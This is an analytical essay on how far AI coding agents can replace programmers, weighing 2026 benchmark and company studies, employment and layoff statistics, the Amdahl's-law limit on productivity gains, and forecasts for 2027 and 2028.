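Agents do worse on the jobs people bring them at work than on benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own tasks, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Two months later, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's figures showed that agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

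The two statements are compatible, because agents can succeed at some tasks that take several days and fail at many short ones. The claim that agents "can do tasks of a few days" is therefore weak evidence that they will succeed at any particular task.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80 percent horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The size of the gap is doubtful, since Naam estimated the METR side from a different index of AI ability, and some of the tasks employees set may have been impossible. It is not surprising that the METR horizons are longer, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, so that a newcomer can attempt them, whereas most office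 work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the existing code.

### Five kinds of software work

The procedure for judging limits starts with a checkable claim, for example, that by the end of 2028, more than half of the changes American software companies release will reach customers without anyone having written or read the code. Professional software developers do at least five things that a demonstration of code-writing omits or only partly covers.

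The gap is closing fastest in writing code itself. The best 80 percent horizon rose from 49 minutes for a model released in November 2025 to about three hours for one released in April 2026. That month METR reported early results from the MirrorCode benchmark as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take weeks. Reliability still limits the use of AI on long jobs, and cost limits heavy users. Some of OpenAI's top researchers use $23,000 worth of agent computing a day.

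Agents are much worse at testing. Luu says everyone he has talked to who cares about quality considers the tests agents write by default somewhere between worthless and marginally useful. Em Chu, a compiler engineer he quotes, calls them "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". People who did almost no testing before are delighted with these tests, which is also reasonable.

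Agents test software better when a person directs them to use fuzzing, in which a computer generates a huge number of inputs and checks that some rule always holds. For example, a program that sorts names should always return the same names it was given, in order. Luu reports that fuzzers written by agents find real bugs in most projects within minutes, though they miss basic things that a fuzzer hastily written by a person would cover. Nobody seems to have measured how fast this gap is closing. Luu's informants say that AI companies train models mainly on tasks somebody has built a training environment for. If they are right, agents could get better at testing quickly once somebody builds an environment for it, because it is easy to check whether a model has found a planted bug.

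Practitioners disagree most about review. Luu is comfortable releasing code that no person has read, because he spent a decade at Centaur, a company that designed processors and did not review code by default. About 20 designers and 20 test engineers there kept about 1,000 machines generating and running tests, and by his account customers encountered fewer than one significant bug a year. When people say skipping review is too risky with millions of users, he replies that their own reviewed software has perhaps a thousand times as many bugs per person. Sawicki also sees more programmers skipping thorough review, since it would hold everything up, and notes that programmers are seldom punished for mistakes.

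Centaur is good evidence that heavy testing can replace review, but career testers ran its tests. Chu complains that agents lack the adversarial habits of mind that made those tests work. Luu has not found a way for agents to keep improving quality without outside feedback, such as occasional human direction or customer complaints. He warns that at hundreds or thousands of changes a day, anything that tests don't constrain will rapidly get worse. At his current employer, a person still reviews the fixes that his agents write from customers' support requests. The technical part of the gap will shrink as agents' tests improve. The rest of the gap depends on trust, and a company can close that part overnight by changing its rules or leave it in place indefinitely.

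Maintaining a large old system is hard partly because much of what matters about it is unwritten. In METR's trials, AI first slowed experienced programmers down on large projects and later seemed to speed some of them up, so the gap is probably closing, though the evidence is weak. Naam finds that the 80 percent horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. But an old system has the advantage that it already runs, so if the job is to rewrite it without changing what it does, as with the video games, the new version can be checked against it. Changing what it does is harder, because the old behaviour no longer shows what is correct.

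Agents have improved at deciding what to build, but from a low base. In METR's (2026) tests, Claude Mythos 5 solved tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it chose the wrong measures of success on an open-ended research task. Anthropic claims that people now make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions in its research, according to The Decoder. The figure is self-reported and counts a decision to try another setting the same as a decision to abandon a project. OpenAI says its people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Better models should narrow this gap in judgment, but METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to verify.

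The last step of the procedure is to write down what would change the forecast. These results, by the end of 2027, would be reasonable choices:

| Work | Main kind of limit | Result that would change the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Reliability, cost | The best 80% horizon has not grown for a year |
| Testing | Reliability | Agents told only to "write tests" find as many planted bugs as career testers |
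| Review | Trust | Several large companies release mostly unread code for a year without more faults |
| Maintaining old systems | Reliability | Agents finish 80% of two-to-four-hour jobs in a company's own code without help |
| Deciding what to build | Reliability, trust | Authors accept most of the agents' papers in a larger repeat of the Kirgis experiment |

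## Whether AI has replaced programmers

AI has not replaced programmers as an occupation. The number of Americans in coding jobs was still growing in late 2025, though more slowly than before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies have become less willing to hire beginners, and AI may be one reason. Programmers who use AI write far more code than they used to, but the amount of software they finish has risen much less.

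### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer got accepted. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually check before it is accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

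The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of the rise came from AI, the study measured how each developer's output changed after they first used an AI tool, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, reaching 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at about the same time, and AI could have caused all of it or none, so AI multiplied output by somewhere between about 1.5 and 2.09.

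The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in output. The heaviest users of AI roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Starting to use AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. In METR's first trial, AI was also least helpful on large, long-established projects.

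The company put no limit on its spending on AI tools, so these gains are probably larger than a typical firm would get. The company also did not shrink. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while output per developer doubled, so about 50% more people must have been submitting changes, including some managers who had returned to coding.

Reviewing became the bottleneck. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each handled twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers filled the gap, and their coverage rose from 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality but weaker evidence against faults that build up slowly.

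### From code to finished software

Pull requests are a step towards a product people can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at several steps before and after the pull request for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where most open-source programmers keep their code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because a developer from the week of adoption might have been using AI privately. That would have hidden part of the effect.

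They separated three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that work alongside the programmer; and agents that work alone until they finish a task. This is how much output rose for developers who had adopted all three:

| What developers produced | Multiple of previous output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
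| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at almost every step towards the user. Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number had grown since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, had not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps found almost no audience. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people are slow to discover them, and it isn't clear from the data which.

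The study does not cover software that companies write for their own staff or sell to other companies. A program that handles claims might be much more useful to an insurer than another to-do list is to an app store. Releases also vary in size, so a 30 percent rise in their number could come with a larger rise in the amount of software they contain.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, of which 36 are coding. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the coding takes 13 hours and the whole release takes 77. The team can then make about 1.3 times as many releases in the same time. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work s times,

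total speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. In the GitHub figures, commits sped up by a factor of 2.8 and releases by a factor of 1.3, so p(1 − 1/2.8) = 1 − 1/1.3, and p is about 0.36.

This value is only an illustration. The number of commits doesn't measure speed, because a developer may simply save work more often. Measuring coding by lines of code instead gives a p of 0.24, and using pull requests gives 0.38. The formula also assumes that the other work stays the same, but in practice more code means more to review. The share of time that developers spend coding ranges from 9 to 61 percent across studies, so 0.36 is plausible, but so are many other values.

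The formula is more useful for showing what would have to change for a much larger gain:

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Coding 2.8 times as fast | Coding 10 times as fast | Coding instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.4 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.8 | 9.2 | 100 |

If coding is 36 percent of the work, even an agent that wrote perfect code instantly would raise output by less than 60 percent. A model that is better at coding but does nothing else is therefore much less useful than one that takes over some of the other work.

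Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's main operating system in the 1960s, divided the difficulty of software into two parts in his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet". Accidental difficulty comes from the tools, such as clumsy programming languages, and better tools can remove it. Essential difficulty lies in working out exactly what the program should do in every case. Removing all the accidental difficulty would make programmers ten times as productive only if that difficulty took up at least nine-tenths of their effort, and Brooks thought earlier inventions had already removed most of it.

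In 1986, people already hoped that AI would transform programming, but Brooks did not expect it to. His arithmetic is right, but his conclusion depends on tools helping only with the accidental part of programming, and not with deciding what the software should do. An AI agent can at least propose a rule for what should happen to a customer's loyalty points when she returns half an order, which a compiler can't do. The share of the work that AI can speed up is therefore not fixed.

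### How many programmers there are

*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) uses the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. It defines coders as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, and finds that their employment has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than before it.

Technology companies were also struggling in late 2022, so Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, had to separate the industry's troubles from changes that affected coders in particular. Suppose half of all coders work in an industry that grows by 2 percent and half in one that shrinks by 10 percent. If nothing else has changed for coders, their number should fall by 4 percent. The three-point slowdown remains after this adjustment, so companies seem to be employing a smaller proportion of coders than they otherwise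 would have.

Coder employment kept growing, so The Decoder misread the figures when it reported that programmer employment was "still falling by about three percentage points a year" even after the adjustment. Three years of slower growth would still leave roughly 9 percent fewer coders than the old trend implied.

The timing gives reason to doubt that AI caused the whole slowdown. It began around the end of 2022, when AI tools could do little more than complete a line of code, and years before agents could handle long tasks. Managers may have held back on hiring because they expected AI to improve, or companies may have hired less because they had taken on too many programmers during the pandemic.

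Lemire (2026) points out in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that software developers made up a larger share of the American population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay was slightly higher, at about $148,000. These figures are strong evidence against mass unemployment but weak evidence about the effect of AI, because 2021 came before the peak in hiring and 2025 was largely over before the strongest agents appeared.

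Official statistics also distinguish software developers, who design systems, from computer programmers, who mainly turn other people's designs into code. There were nearly five developers for every programmer in 2022. Programmers are paid much less, and their number has been falling for about two decades. So if a "programmer" is someone who only writes code to other people's designs, the occupation was shrinking long before AI could write code.

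### Beginners and experienced workers

The best evidence on young workers comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used ADP's records for between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15 percent in July 2025.

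Experienced workers had no comparable gap. In the same two exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent.

Companies mostly did not dismiss the young workers they had. Departures fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, so the gap came from hiring. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas similarly found that, since November 2023, the chance that a young person entering the labour market finds a job in a highly exposed occupation within the first month has fallen by more than three percentage points.

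These figures cover many occupations, including customer service, and the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer jobs altogether. For programmers specifically, the evidence is thinner but points the same way:

| Group | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Young software developers | Employment fell 20% | Tech Times UK |
| Software jobs of all levels | Listings rose 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles | Tech Times UK |
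| Beginner developers | Job advertisements fell 27% in four years | Lichtenberg |
| Senior developers | Pay jumped | Lichtenberg |

The first two rows come from Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026). The others come from research by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies job advertisements, and Girls Who Code, a charity that teaches programming, as described in Lichtenberg's *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut* (2026). The four-year comparison starts near the top of a hiring boom. Pallás notes in *Good Night, and Good Luck* (2026) that advertisements for software jobs peaked before ChatGPT existed, so part of the fall would probably have happened without it.

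It is unclear how much AI has contributed to the gap for young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators rather than estimates of AI's effect. The main reason to suspect AI is that the falls are concentrated in jobs where people mostly use it to do tasks for them, while employment has held steady or grown in jobs where people mostly use it to help them do tasks themselves. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked.

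The main reason to doubt that AI is responsible is education. On one measure, employment of young workers fell 18 percentage points further in the jobs most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference was half that, 9 points, with a margin of error that just includes zero. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be reducing graduate employment because it is good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment for education removes part of its real effect.

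The payroll sample also contains few very small firms, and it shows a larger gap than national surveys do. *AI tooling replaces entry-level coders* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) reports that smaller businesses have been taking on some of the new graduates whom large companies no longer hire. *Tech "Job-pocalypse" Exaggerated says CodeYourFuture* (The Global Recruiter, 2026) reports that 48 percent of British firms plan to increase their software hiring. CodeYourFuture, which did the survey, trains people for such jobs, and the firms may not carry out their plans.

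### Layoffs credited to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, 71 percent more than in October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 28 percent of the November cuts to AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, or 21 percent of the total, according to a Chinese summary of the same data (中财网, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026).

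These numbers are a poor measure of what AI has done to programmers. They cover every occupation, and in November the companies that blamed AI were mostly outside the technology industry. Total announced cuts were also 41 percent lower than in the same months of 2025. Most importantly, the numbers are based on the reasons employers give, and an employer may prefer to blame AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, call this "AI washing". Their *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026) examines several well-known cases. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, who had once predicted that Bitcoin would become the world's currency, announced 4,000 layoffs at his payments company, Block, and credited AI. Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure, and a data scientist there said she had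 seen "very limited gains in productivity". In April the social media company Snap cut about 1,000 jobs and also cited AI, but an activist investor had been demanding savings. Snap made 150 of the cuts across many roles in one division, whereas AI would be expected to remove programming jobs throughout the company. When the press linked 3,000 cuts at Intuit, which makes accounting software, to its deals with AI companies, its chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI".

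Their best evidence comes from New York. Since March 2025 the state has asked companies that give legal notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if technology or automation was a cause. More than 160 companies gave notice in the first full year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026 one had, the coffee company Nespresso, for 46 workers. That is 0.2 percent of the roughly 25,000 workers dismissed, about a hundredth of the share that employers attribute to AI in their public announcements. The New York figure may be too low, because ticking the box brings a company no benefit and might attract criticism. The true share is probably between the two, and neither figure is evidence that AI has caused mass layoffs of programmers.

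Some companies cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work later. In a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21 percent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI they had already introduced. The cuts made in anticipation are real job losses, but they are evidence of what executives believe AI will do.

### The case that deciding and delivering will stay human

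Narayanan and Kapoor describe software work as a sandwich with three layers. Engineers first decide what to build, then design and write the code, and finally deliver the result, which includes testing it, connecting it to other systems and taking responsibility for it when it fails. AI has shrunk the middle layer. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the other two are hard to automate, and that better models alone will not change this.

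The argument for the top layer, deciding what to build, is that it requires weighing users' needs, the market, the organisation's priorities and sometimes the law. Once AI can make a particular decision well, every competitor can use it to do the same, so a company has to gain its advantage from harder decisions. A shop that uses an agent to design its checkout page gains no advantage over rivals whose agents design equally good ones, so its engineers have to find another way to be better.

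The argument for the bottom layer concerns both reliability and responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor think that companies that released important code without understanding it would now be risking their existence. Even if AI became reliable, societies could use laws, contracts and professional norms to keep people accountable. They compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who has to control the machine that does the lifting.

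If this is right, better coding models will make little difference, because the middle layer is already so thin that even making it instant would add little, as the first row of the table above shows. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) described a slide by Narayanan that showed the outer layers growing as the middle shrank. At the company that ordered its engineers to double their output, each reviewer's load also doubled, which fits that picture.

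Narayanan and Kapoor also expect demand for software to grow enough to keep engineers employed, and perhaps to raise their number. Whether demand grows that much depends on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. Suppose programmers become G times as productive, the price of software falls in proportion, and each 1 percent fall in price raises the amount people buy by ε percent. Then the number of programmers is multiplied by G^(ε − 1). If G is 1.3, employment rises by 14 percent when ε is 1.5 and falls by 12 percent when ε is 0.5.

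The growth in programming jobs since the 1950s suggests that ε has been well above 1 for software. Farming jobs fell because people can eat only so much, however cheap food becomes. The flat use of new apps is evidence that demand for consumer software may also have limits. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that apps compete for people's limited attention, whereas companies still have many processes they could turn into software. Crane and Soto, who are neutral on the question, say that nobody can know in advance which effect will be larger, and that demand is more likely to keep up in the long run than in the short run.

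### The case that replacement has begun

People who expect AI to replace programmers can accept the sandwich and deny that people will keep its outer layers. Delivery is already changing. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about a fifth to more than four-fifths in little over a year, and people stopped looking at a third of pull requests. The company's measures of quality did not get noticeably worse. Review is supposed to stay with people for reasons of responsibility, but it moved largely to AI as soon as there was too much of it.

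The same thing is happening among AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and that share barely changed. For developers who ran fleets of agents, the share reviewed by people fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to under 30 percent. This is evidence that programmers review a smaller share of code when agents produce a lot of it, but it does not show that the unreviewed code was good.

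Agents are also getting better at deciding what to build. In the GitHub study, each generation of tools increased the number of releases as well as the amount of code. Autocomplete alone increased releases by 10 percent, and all three generations together increased them by 30 percent. If agents come to do 90 percent of the work ten times as fast, output per programmer would rise more than fivefold, and demand for software would have to rise as much to keep everyone employed.

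Keeping a human in charge may not preserve many programming jobs. A crane still needs an operator, but it does lifting that once took a large gang of labourers. A law that requires somebody to answer for a program does not limit how many programs one person may answer for. The cost of AI tools offers little protection either. By April 2026 the company in He and colleagues' study was spending $856 a month per developer on its main AI tool, about 7 percent of the average American developer's pay.

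Slower hiring is also a form of replacement. If 8 percent of a company's programmers leave each year and it hires nobody in their place, it will have half as many after a little over eight years without laying anyone off. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that AI's effect works through slower hiring, because dismissing staff is expensive and loses the knowledge that makes AI useful. If so, the absence of layoffs, which takes up much of their essay, is weak evidence that AI is not replacing anyone. The payroll data match the pattern that gradual replacement would produce. Companies are keeping the people they have and hiring fewer beginners, which leaves fewer people who could become senior engineers in the 2030s.

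This is a strong objection to arguing from layoffs, but it does not explain why total coder employment is still growing. If AI were replacing programmers in general, companies would have little reason to pay more for senior ones. The evidence so far fits a narrower claim, that AI and experienced programmers together can do some of the work beginners used to do. Whether experienced programmers are replaced next depends on the outer layers, and the "won't" in Narayanan and Kapoor's title is stronger than their evidence supports. Their best argument for it is that people can choose to keep other people responsible. Sweden made a similar choice when it required food shops to take cash, but a country can also choose the opposite.

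### What each side expects by 2027 and 2028

Narayanan and Kapoor predict, without giving dates, that mass layoffs will not come even if AI becomes perfect at writing code, and that there will probably be more software engineers. Dario Amodei forecast AI that codes from end to end by early 2028, but he put no date on companies needing fewer engineers. The table restates both positions as checkable claims, using numbers that neither side has endorsed.

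| Measure | Latest figure | If people keep deciding and delivering | If agents take over those stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| US coder employment | Growing, about 3 points a year slower than before | Still growing in 2027 and 2028 | Shrinks in 2027, and faster in 2028 |
| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | No gap | No gap by the end of 2028 | A gap appears in 2027 and passes 10% in 2028 |
| Releases per developer, compared with before AI | 1.3 times | Below about 1.6 in both years | Above 1.6 in 2027 and above 2 in 2028 |
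| Pull requests that a person reviews, at companies that use AI heavily | 68% at one company | Levels off in 2027 | Below half in 2027 and below a quarter in 2028 |

The second row is the most informative because the two sides disagree most clearly about experienced workers. The 1.6 in the third row comes from the rough estimate that coding is 36 percent of the work, so a figure slightly above 1.6 would prove little.

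If the gap for workers under 26 keeps widening at the pace of the past year, it will reach about 25 percent by the end of 2027 and 30 percent by the end of 2028. People who expect AI to replace programmers would take that as confirmation. But Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the same numbers, because they expect many individual careers to suffer while overall demand for engineers stays healthy.
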